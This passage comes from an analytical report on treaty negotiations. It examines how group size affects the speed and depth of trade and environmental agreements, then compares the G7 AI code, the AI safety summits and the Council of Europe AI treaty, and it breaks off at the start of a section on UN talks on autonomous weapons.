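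It is harder to say how much the lack of an agreed voting rule mattered in the plastics talks, because it was partly a result of the same conflict. Governments that expect to lose votes have the most reason to oppose a voting rule, and the oil producers did so at the second session, before delegates had a draft treaty to discuss. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the interests behind it. But the high seas talks suggest settling the rule before negotiations begin. The General Assembly fixed it in the mandate for that conference, whereas the mandate for plastics left it to the negotiators, so the countries with the most to lose could make its terms their first condition for taking part.

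## What studies of many treaties find about numbers, speed and depth

Researchers have collected data on dozens or hundreds of agreements because a few case studies can't show how far a pattern holds. With enough cases, they can compare negotiations that differ in size but are alike in other respects, such as the wealth of the countries involved. These comparisons aren't experiments, because governments choose whom to bargain with and may prefer small groups for subjects that would have gone quickly, or slowly, in any format.

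### How much each extra party slows the talks

Moser and Rose searched news archives for the start and end dates of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. These are deals among a limited set of countries, often only two, and the talks took 28 months on average. The economists used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is a deal, and the hazard is the rate at which talks that are still under way reach one. The model is

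h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), can rise or fall as the talks go on. Each x is a feature of the negotiation, and its coefficient β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard.

The coefficient β on the natural logarithm of the number of countries is −0.642, so doubling the number multiplies the hazard by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64, a cut of 36 percent. Given the standard error of 0.13, the true cut probably lies between 24 and 46 percent. If two countries have a 5 percent chance of reaching a deal in any given month, four would have a chance of about 3.2 percent, and eight about 2.1 percent. If these chances stayed constant, the talks would last 20 months on average with two countries, 31 with four and 49 with eight.

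Talks among countries from more than one region also finish at about half the rate of talks within a region. The model predicts an equally large difference from tripling the number of countries. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner, but countries that already trade heavily with each other do not, which surprised Moser and Rose.

Moser and Rose's result on numbers may partly reflect the difference between having two parties and having several. Two-country talks finished at about 2.8 times the rate of larger ones, and Moser and Rose can't estimate either effect precisely when they include both this distinction and the number of countries in their model. The coefficient on the number of countries also loses statistical significance when they control at the same time for whether a trade bloc, the European Union or the United States took part. Finally, their sample contains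 only signed agreements, so if large groups fail more often than small ones, it makes large groups look better than they are.

Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, also find that having more countries slows trade talks, but by much less. They studied 198 negotiations since 1990, which lasted from 26 days (India and Sri Lanka) to nearly 14 years (Australia and South Korea). Unlike Moser and Rose, they first modelled which countries start negotiating, because governments tend to pick convenient partners. With this adjustment, each additional country makes the talks about 2 percent longer. They cite Mölders (2015), who also found that trade talks become harder to conclude as the number of delegations grows.

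The two estimates imply very different delays for a large group. Talks among 23 countries would take about 58 percent longer than talks between two by Lechner and Wüthrich's figure, and almost five times as long by Moser and Rose's, assuming a constant monthly chance of agreement. Part of the gap arises because Moser and Rose assume that the first few added countries matter most, while Lechner and Wüthrich assume that every added country has the same percentage effect. The evidence that larger numbers slow trade talks is fairly good, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to rely on any one figure.

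Trade talks may also be unrepresentative. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) covered 168 agreements on security and other subjects, and tested the number of parties among other factors. The finding she emphasises is that when an intergovernmental organisation makes the first proposal, negotiations over security agreements take longer and other negotiations take less time. Lechner and Wüthrich likewise cite her on the role of outside organisations, and cite Moser and Rose on group size. Her main result doesn't support the claim that larger groups are slower, though it suggests that the same format can have opposite effects on different subjects.

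### The GATT and WTO rounds

The world trade rounds are the most familiar evidence that numbers cause delay. Moser and Rose give these figures:

| Round | Start and end | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | April–October 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | April–August 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | September 1950–April 1951 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | January 1955–May 1956 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | September 1960–July 1962 | 26 | 22 |
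| Kennedy | May 1964–June 1967 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | September 1973–November 1979 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | September 1986–April 1994 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | November 2001, no deal | 153 | More than 123 by 2012 |

Some early rounds don't fit the pattern. The Torquay round of 1950–51 had 38 participants and took only seven months, while the Dillon round a decade later had 26 and took 22 months. This is partly due to how participants are counted. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge 2021) counts GATT's members instead, and gives 33 for Torquay, 35 for the second Geneva round and 40 for Dillon. By that count, every larger round took longer than every smaller one. But membership rose by only about a fifth between Torquay and Dillon, while the talks took three times as long, so something besides the number of members must have changed.

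The agenda is the most likely explanation. Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, and governments wanted some easy cuts to establish a track record. By the 1960s they had made those cuts, and later rounds covered new subjects and included new members. There were only nine rounds, and the date, agenda and membership all changed together, so it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered. This is why Moser and Rose turned to regional agreements.

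Lechner and Wüthrich provide better evidence on how the agenda affects speed, because they measured how far each agreement went beyond what its members had already accepted in earlier deals. Democracies usually finish negotiating sooner. When a tenth of the provisions are new, the model predicts 789 days for a fairly democratic group and 985 for a less democratic one. This advantage disappears once about 19 percent of the provisions are new, a level that roughly a third of the agreements reached. Democratic governments had the most trouble with services, investment, intellectual property and technical standards. A small group that takes on an unfamiliar subject may therefore lose much of the speed it expected.

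### Agreements with an end date

Fearon's model predicts that states will hold out longer over terms that will bind them for longer. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) tested this on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements, including those with an end date. The paper concludes that negotiators can choose between a quicker deal and one that may last longer.

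Random sampling across subjects makes this finding easier to generalise than findings from studies of trade alone. The finding doesn't show that adding an end date would halve the time for a given treaty, because governments may choose end dates mainly for modest or technical agreements that would have been quick anyway.

Escape clauses, which let a member suspend some obligations in an emergency, also make a commitment less final. Lechner and Wüthrich score them on a scale from 0 to 5 and find that talks are about 11 percent shorter for each extra point. Talks are longer when the conditions for using the clauses are stricter. These findings seem to fit the idea that states fight less over terms they can get out of. But Lechner and Wüthrich think the link between escape clauses and shorter talks counts against part of Fearon's argument, since the clauses can also help an agreement survive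 and so make its terms worth fighting over. Letting members suspend some obligations may therefore save time without the whole agreement having to expire.

### Which terms deter countries from joining

If depth and breadth conflict, demanding treaties should have fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), using 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and counted its ratifications up to 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. The table gives the change in ratifications associated with each feature when the others stay the same.

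| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Financial or technical help for all members | +79% |
| Financial or technical help for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Only the results for numerical targets support the idea that depth deters members, and help for developing countries can more than offset that effect. The model predicts that a treaty with both would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither. For the ozone treaty, which has both, it predicts 145 ratifications, close to the actual 164. It is less accurate for the Kyoto Protocol, predicting 64 ratifications when the actual number was 109.

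Bernauer and colleagues had expected countries to value a secretariat's services, so the negative result surprised them. They suggest the reason may be that governments create new secretariats mainly for ambitious treaties, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when they leave out protocols. They also checked whether countries prefer treaties whose members decide by unanimity, since a veto would protect them from unwelcome decisions later. Such treaties attracted no more ratifications than others. Negotiators often defend consensus as necessary for broad membership. This finding doesn't support that argument, but it concerns decisions under a finished treaty, not the talks that produce one.

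Recording only whether a treaty has certain features is a poor way to measure its depth. A numerical target may require no more than a country already plans to do. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement clauses in environmental treaties may be too mild to worry anyone, which would explain why they don't deter countries from joining.

A more serious problem is that the study covers only finished treaties. If negotiators weaken a treaty until most countries can accept it, the final text will deter few of them, even though the conflict between depth and breadth shaped it. The plastics treaty, for example, can't appear in such data because it has no text to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues concede that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter members. Their finding is still useful to negotiators who have chosen a target and want more countries to accept it,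 because it suggests paying for help before weakening the target.

### Did GATT and the WTO weaken as they grew?

A treaty can also lose its effect as members join, even if nobody changes the text. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge looked for this in world trade with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from features such as their size and the distance between them. If two GATT members trade more than the model otherwise predicts, the difference is an estimate of GATT's effect. They treat this effect as GATT's actual depth and ask whether it shrinks as membership grows.

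Their main analysis covers more than 680,000 yearly observations of imports by one country from another between 1948 and 2012. GATT's estimated effect was largest in 1948, when it had ten members for most of the year and increased trade between them by about 20 percent. The effect was no longer statistically detectable once membership passed about 60, around 1964. The WTO was most effective when it started in 1995 with 98 members, but its effect was no longer detectable by 2005, when it had about 148. Bearce and Eldredge make the same argument in the published version of the paper.

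They blame the practice of deciding by consensus, which kept members from agreeing to ban newer forms of protection, so governments could cut tariffs and then shelter their industries with regulations or undervalued currencies. Consensus also weakened enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that right, but any member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so until, in December 2019, only one judge was left, too few to hear a case.

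The explanation is plausible, but the estimates behind it are less solid, especially for GATT. In the full sample, the estimated decline in GATT's effect is hardly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and an effect can become undetectable without shrinking. The result also depends on the method. In a less restrictive model, GATT more than doubled trade between its first members, and its effect weakened as membership grew but never disappeared. In the strictest model, GATT had no detectable effect at any size. The decline in the WTO's effect is more consistent across methods.

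Even if the decline is real, growth in membership may not have caused it. Membership rose nearly every year, so any change over time in the benefit of membership looks like an effect of size. For example, the countries that joined late may have had less to gain from trading with existing members. The model removes trends that affect all of one country's trade, but it can't separate the effect of the institution's size from other changes over time in the benefit of membership.

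Economists disagree about whether the GATT and WTO increased trade on average. *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose, 2002) found little evidence that they did. *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei) estimated that the WTO had raised world trade by about 120 percent, with most of the benefit going to countries that had negotiated actively. Because the average effect is so uncertain, estimates of how it changed with membership deserve even more caution.

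The formal commitments did become deeper. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) point out that eight rounds of negotiations brought average industrial tariffs below 4 percent while membership grew from 23 to 161. A smaller effect across many members can also add up to more trade. Going from 10 members to 50 raises the number of pairs of trading partners 27-fold, from 45 to 1,225, while the estimates for GATT imply that the effect on each pair would fall by about half. A government that cares about world trade as a whole might reasonably prefer the larger, weaker institution.

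### Treaties that started small

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also tried to test their case for sequential construction in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They compared thirteen treaties that were inclusive from the start with seven that grew in stages, and scored the depth of each on a five-point scale.

| | Inclusive from the start | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 13 | 7 |
| Average depth, out of 5 | 1.62 | 3.43 |
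| Average membership | 82 | 23 at first, 94 later |

The sequential treaties were twice as deep by this measure and ended up with more members. A few doubtful scores wouldn't erase the gap in depth, because the seven would have to be overrated by almost two points each. But depth scores depend on judgement, and a scorer who favours treaties that grew in stages could produce such a gap without noticing. With only seven cases, one or two unusual treaties can also change the result a lot.

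Selection is a bigger problem than sample size. Governments that want deep cooperation have a reason to start with a few willing partners, while those that want a statement of principle can invite everyone. The sequential treaties might therefore be deeper because of what their founders wanted, and the same founders might have written a strict treaty in another format. A list of sequential treaties can also miss failures, because a treaty that started small and never attracted anyone else looks like an ordinary small treaty.

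The average founding group had 23 members, near the upper end of what diplomats would call small. The comparison therefore gives little guidance on whether to start with two countries or five.

### Trade restrictions and later growth

In a newer and much larger study, *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) examined 647 environmental agreements and found that those restricting trade gained more members and more amendments after they took effect. The researchers suggest that trade restrictions favour companies with cleaner products, which then lobby for stricter rules, and hurt companies in countries outside the treaty, which press their own governments to join.

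In one of their examples, members of the convention that manages Atlantic tuna restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Belize, Honduras, Panama and others then reformed their fisheries and joined, under pressure from ship operators who wanted access to members' markets.

The conference version of the study covers agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and distinguishes 28 types of provision that restrict trade from 20 that encourage it. Each additional restriction is associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more accessions, for agreements of similar age and length. Provisions that encourage trade show no such link. The association with amendments appears only in treaties that include a procedure for amending them, and it holds after controlling for the treaty's subject and its founders' wealth.

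The link with accessions is weaker. Its coefficient falls by more than half and is only marginally significant once the researchers control for the number of original members. Few of the restrictions penalize countries for staying out. Only 23 treaties in the data regulate imports from non-members, and 32 regulate exports to them, so the study is only indirect evidence for a climate club like Nordhaus's. Morin and colleagues also acknowledge that an earlier statistical study disputes whether trade measures drew countries into the ozone treaty, the best-known example.

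Because an amendment can weaken a treaty as well as strengthen it, the researchers checked a random sample of 183 amendments. About 60 percent clearly improved environmental protection or the institutions behind it, another 30 percent probably did, and only about 2 percent appeared to reduce protection. Treaties with more amendments also tended to gain more members. If new members usually insisted on weaker terms, more of the amendments would probably have reduced protection. But lax decisions at members' meetings or the failure of strict proposals can also weaken a treaty, and counts of amendments would miss both.

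The study also controlled for whether the United States signed at the start and for the number of original members. Agreements that the United States signed at the start gained almost five times as many later members as other agreements, and about four times as many amendments. This may partly reflect American interest in important treaties, but it fits the view that who the founders are matters more than how few they are. Agreements with more original members also had more later amendments and accessions, although the association weakened as the founding group grew. That is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that smaller founding groups lead to more growth.

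Agreements with a funding mechanism gained about two and a half times as many later members as those without one, which agrees with what Bernauer and colleagues found about assistance. Agreements with funding may also have had fewer amendments, perhaps because donors have to pay for new obligations, but this result is only marginally significant.

### How strong the evidence is

The grades below reflect how many data sets support a claim, whether the result holds when the method changes, and how easily governments' choice of negotiating format could have produced it.

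| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| More parties slow trade talks | Fairly strong on direction, weak on size | Different data sets agree that they do, but the estimates are far apart and failed talks are missing |
| More parties slow talks on other subjects | Weak | The trade results may not carry over to arms or the environment |
| Agreements with an end date are quicker to negotiate | Moderate | The sample is random and covers several fields, but end dates may go with easier subjects |
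| Numerical targets deter members | Moderate | The study is large and probably understates the effect |
| Monitoring and enforcement deter members | Weak | The provisions may be too mild to test the claim |
| Help for poorer countries attracts members | Fairly strong | Two studies find large effects, though many of their treaties probably overlap |
| Institutions become less effective as they grow | Weak for GATT, moderate for the WTO | Growth coincided with the passage of time, and GATT's decline depends on the method |
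| Starting small produces deeper treaties | Weak | There are only twenty cases, and founders who want depth may choose to start small |
| Treaties that restrict trade gain more amendments | Moderate | The link survives many controls, but it is still a correlation |
| Treaties that restrict trade gain more members | Weak to moderate | Much of the link disappears after controlling for the number of founders |
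| Members of treaties that started small are more likely to stay | Not tested by these studies | Ratifications and accessions record who joined, so exits like the five from the landmine ban would not show up |

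## AI agreements among invited states: the G7 code, the summits and the Council of Europe treaty

Governments have made too few agreements on AI, too recently, for a statistical study. But three efforts began with a limited group and then opened to others, so we can see what widening did to each. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the European Union also attends, wrote a voluntary code for AI developers. Britain started a series of AI summits, which other countries have since hosted. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI.

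### A code of conduct in five months

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They adopted a code of conduct on 30 October (Council of Europe, 2024).

The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Developers should look for risks before they release a system and watch for misuse afterwards. They should publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and, where possible, mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. They should also prioritise safety research.

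The G7 code is voluntary, and the G7 governments did not promise to enforce it. Seven leading American companies had already promised the White House many of the same things in July 2023, so the code probably changed little for them. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that G7 members disagreed about what kind of international rules to develop, and that such disagreements have restricted governments to high-level measures. They also report that the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier small group founded by fifteen countries in 2020, made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful rules.

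The G7 adopted the code without a way to tell whether anyone was following it. In 2024 its members asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, to develop one (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The resulting reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Governments took five months to write the code and another fifteen to set up the scheme.

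Organisations that take part answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The OECD does not review or verify what they submit, so a company can describe its practices in the best light. Journalists and researchers can still check specific statements in the published reports.

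The OECD launched a second version of the scheme in June 2026, inviting organisations to update their reports every year and simplifying the process partly to bring in small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). More firms may now take part, but the G7 wrote the code for the few developers of the most advanced systems, so one frank report from a leading laboratory would add more than many reports from small firms.

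### Friends without duties

In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group open to supporters of the process inside and outside the G7. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that about 50 countries and regions had joined by then. Membership had reached 66 by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

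The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, and joining it brings no legal duty. Its members exchange information, hold workshops and promote the code. They also carry out an action plan for 2026 "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

Adding countries therefore did not change the code. Newcomers had no reason to ask for weaker terms because the code was not binding, and the G7 did not reopen the text to attract them. The Copenhagen Accord grew just as easily in 2010, when each new country could write its own climate pledge. The Friends Group also adds little to the share of advanced AI development that the process covers, because the United States was already a founder of the process and China, the other leading developer, has not joined.

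### Four summits, four texts

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety in June 2023 and held it that November at Bletchley Park. He invited China despite objections from some members of his own party. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

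| Summit | Countries attending | Countries endorsing the main text | Who held back | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | 28 and the EU | Nobody | To study the risks of the most capable models together, with a shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | About the same number | 10 and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | China attended the ministers' session but did not sign | To propose thresholds for severe risk; 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks |
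| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 | About 60 | The United States and Britain | General priorities such as access, jobs and lower energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 100 | 86 at first, 89 within days | No leading AI power | Voluntary projects, with no concrete obligations |

Counts of the New Delhi signatories vary because more governments signed after the summit and because some outlets counted international organisations as countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU.

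The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

### Did safety shrink as the guest list grew?

Critics of the later summits say that safety became less central as the hosts invited more countries and added more subjects. The texts largely support this. The Bletchley declaration was mainly about risk, and Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced general-purpose systems. In Seoul, ministers went further and said they would develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit.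 The 16 companies, including one from China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

The Paris statement contained no such thresholds for governments. Its signatories briefly praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but most of their priorities concerned other subjects. In New Delhi, safety and trust was one of seven themes; others included skills, science and economic growth. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomes a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI.

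It is less clear that the longer guest list caused the change. The number of guests barely changed between Bletchley and Seoul, even though the safety commitments became stronger. The number then rose sharply in Paris, but the host and the agenda changed too, and President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier. As with the world trade rounds, too many factors changed at once to isolate the effect of the guest list from only four meetings.

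Governments choose whether to sign a summit declaration, so one that dislikes the text can decline without blocking it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. A host could therefore invite a hundred countries and still publish strong commitments with thirty signatures. But hosts tend to want many signatures, which are easier to get for weak commitments. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but joined a larger group of signatories in New Delhi a year later, which suggests that it objected to the Paris text rather than to the other signatories.

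Governments had not accepted binding safety measures at the Bletchley or Seoul summits, so the New Delhi declaration did not replace legal obligations with voluntary ones. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) nevertheless describes the declaration as a sign of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures. The summits did come to focus less on safety, and they lost some political pressure.

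The summits also had no way to protect what earlier summits had agreed. In the model with 31 states, a founding group's strict policy partly survives because newcomers need two thirds of the votes to loosen it. At the summits, each host starts a new text, so a country that endorsed the New Delhi declaration did not have to accept anything from Bletchley. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft of the New Delhi text that still had a blank for the number of participating countries.

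### The case for a wider agenda

The hosts of the later summits had a good reason for changing the subject. The New Delhi declaration starts from the principle that people everywhere should share the benefits of AI, and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes its aim of "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". For a government whose citizens have little access to computing power or to models that work in their languages, being left out is a more immediate danger than an advanced system escaping control. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. The other states have little reason to support rules that others wrote for a technology to which they have little access.

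Countries could also exchange access for safety commitments, much as the ozone treaty exchanged funding for limits on CFCs. The New Delhi declaration contained elements of such a deal, but richer countries did not commit to a definite amount of help, and poorer ones accepted no safety obligation in return. The hosts can fairly say that development belongs on the agenda, but including it has not yet led to any restraint.

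### The safety institutes drop the word "safety"

Some of the safety work moved from the summits into smaller bodies. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley came out in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Around the time of the first summit, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models, and other countries followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members.

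The institutes test models together and compare their methods, which is technical work that willing partners can do without a treaty. They do it because two laboratories can get different results from the same model if they word the questions or score the answers differently. Their joint exercises have covered several languages, as well as AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

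Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A change of priorities in a few important governments is a better explanation for the loss of "safety" from its name than wider membership, which cannot be the cause because the network still had its original ten members. That change probably also explains part of what happened at the summits. The new name is also a fairly accurate description of the network's work, since its members mostly study how to measure what models can do.

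Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It will have to decide whether to write another declaration or return to unfinished work, such as the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

### The Council of Europe: two years for a treaty

The Council of Europe had been considering an AI treaty since 2019, well before the G7 or Britain took up the subject. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence 25 months later, on 17 May 2024. All 46 members could take part. The Council also admitted the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. China, India and Russia did not take part.

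Much of the first year went by without serious bargaining. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, interviewed participants and found that the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's 27 members, had deliberately slowed the talks. The EU was still writing its AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, and did not want to accept treaty obligations that might conflict with the Act. The Commission received its negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious talks began the following spring. The governments then settled the text in about a year.

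The governments negotiating the Council of Europe treaty saved time by drafting it in a smaller group. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry could attend the full meetings, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and kept its documents confidential. Officials told Hoxtell that this made the talks quicker and more candid, because negotiating positions had been leaking. Campaigners had little time to comment on the drafts they received, but they helped secure a requirement to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights.

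Only Council of Europe members could vote, but Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the treaty talks. The United States had influence without a vote because most of the other participants wanted it to sign and it could refuse.

### Whether to cover private companies

The treaty's first drafts covered AI activities by both public and private bodies. They also gave people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights by July 2023. She concludes that the treaty's concrete level of protection fell during the talks.

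The dispute over companies continued into 2024. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Its officials had no broad federal AI law to build on and did not want to get ahead of Congress. They proposed that the treaty cover other companies only if a government opted in. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a government opted out, which would have made any exemption visible. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

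The EU itself was divided. According to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, Germany, France, Spain and four other members favoured a limited scope because more countries would accept it. They could be flexible because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty covered.

Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must address the risks that private companies' use of AI creates for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's commentary, these measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation. A government could therefore argue that encouraging companies to follow a code like the G7's was enough.

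Hoxtell treats this as a victory for the American position. Stoyanova is less sure that the choice matters much, because both options carry a duty to address the risks and the line between them is hard to draw. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that, in the declarations so far, Norway will apply the principles to companies and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

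The Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. This unequal coverage matters more for AI than it might for other technologies, because private companies develop most of the advanced systems.

### National security: the other exemption

The United States and the EU reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI. They reasoned that governments using AI for repression would then have to accept real limits or stay out, and that democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds. But EU members had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

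The United States gave way. Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It does cover ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when governments use them for civilian purposes.

Inviting outsiders therefore explains only part of the dilution. American participation helped weaken the rules on companies, with support from Britain, a Council member. The national security exemption came from the European core, and a purely European negotiation would almost certainly have included it.

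### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU signed for all 27 of its member countries, so none of them is listed separately.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)). The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Three of the 15 Council members that have signed must still ratify, along with at least one more signatory of any kind.

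The AI treaty needs only five ratifications to take effect. The landmine ban needed 40, yet it took effect 15 months after governments signed it. The AI treaty had waited longer than that for its second ratification. A low threshold evidently does not help much if few governments feel any urgency. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2024 that countries tend to ratify Council of Europe treaties slowly, which is a particular problem for a technology that changes quickly.

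The EU's ratification, the only one, is also weak evidence of the treaty's depth, because the EU will comply mainly by applying a law it already has, as the United States did with the mercury convention. Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify the AI treaty. If he is right, the negotiators weakened the rules on companies partly for a country that will not be bound by them. Kyoto's negotiators similarly made concessions to the United States and then had to proceed without it.

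The treaty has also not spread beyond the countries that wrote it. All 21 signatories took part in the talks, and six of the eleven non-members invited to the talks have not signed. A country that was not involved can join by invitation (European Commission, 2025), but some may not want to. Roberts and colleagues point out that states have refused to ratify earlier Council of Europe treaties they did not help to draft, and have called instead for a more representative process at the United Nations. Hoxtell is more hopeful, because Brazil, Chile, Ghana, South Korea and others have shown interest in becoming observers.

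The treaty could still become stricter. Once it is in force, its members will meet regularly and can add amendments and protocols. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to go from their first convention to binding limits, but the AI convention was 29 months old in late October 2026 and had not yet taken effect.

### The same governments at different speeds

| | G7 code | AI summits | Council of Europe treaty |
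|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 7 countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU | 57 countries and the EU |
| Time to the first text | 5 months | 5 months, from announcement to declaration | 25 months |
| Depth | Detailed but voluntary, and aimed at companies | Statements of intent, with voluntary promises by companies | Binding once in force, but general and with large exemptions |
| Widening | 66 members in the Friends Group | About 90 countries endorsed the 2026 text | No signatories from outside the negotiations |
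| Effect on content | None on the code itself | Safety became one theme among several | Negotiators weakened the text before adopting it |

The number of countries may not fully explain the treaty's slower pace. All the G7 members and the EU took part in the treaty talks, and the hardest dispute was largely among them, so it would have remained without the other 50 countries. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan were on one side and the Commission on the other. In 2023 these same governments quickly agreed on what companies should do voluntarily, then spent months arguing over whether a treaty should oblige governments to regulate those companies.

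This fits Fearon's point that states hold out longer over terms that will bind them for longer. It also means the speed of the G7 code is weak evidence that a small group could quickly write binding rules for AI. The closest comparison would be a small group negotiating hard limits on the most advanced systems, which none of these three efforts attempted.

Roberts and colleagues observe that the ability to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Only the summits brought all three together. China endorsed the declaration at Bletchley, where the subject was catastrophic risk, so a focus on safety did not in itself keep China away. But the declaration required no government to give anything up, so the summits have not shown whether the three would agree to one that did.

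## AI at the United Nations: autonomous weapons, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has two separate sets of talks on AI. The first, on weapons that choose their own targets, began in 2014 under a convention that now has 128 members. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. The second, on civilian AI, takes place under the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members can vote and no single government can block a decision.

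### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

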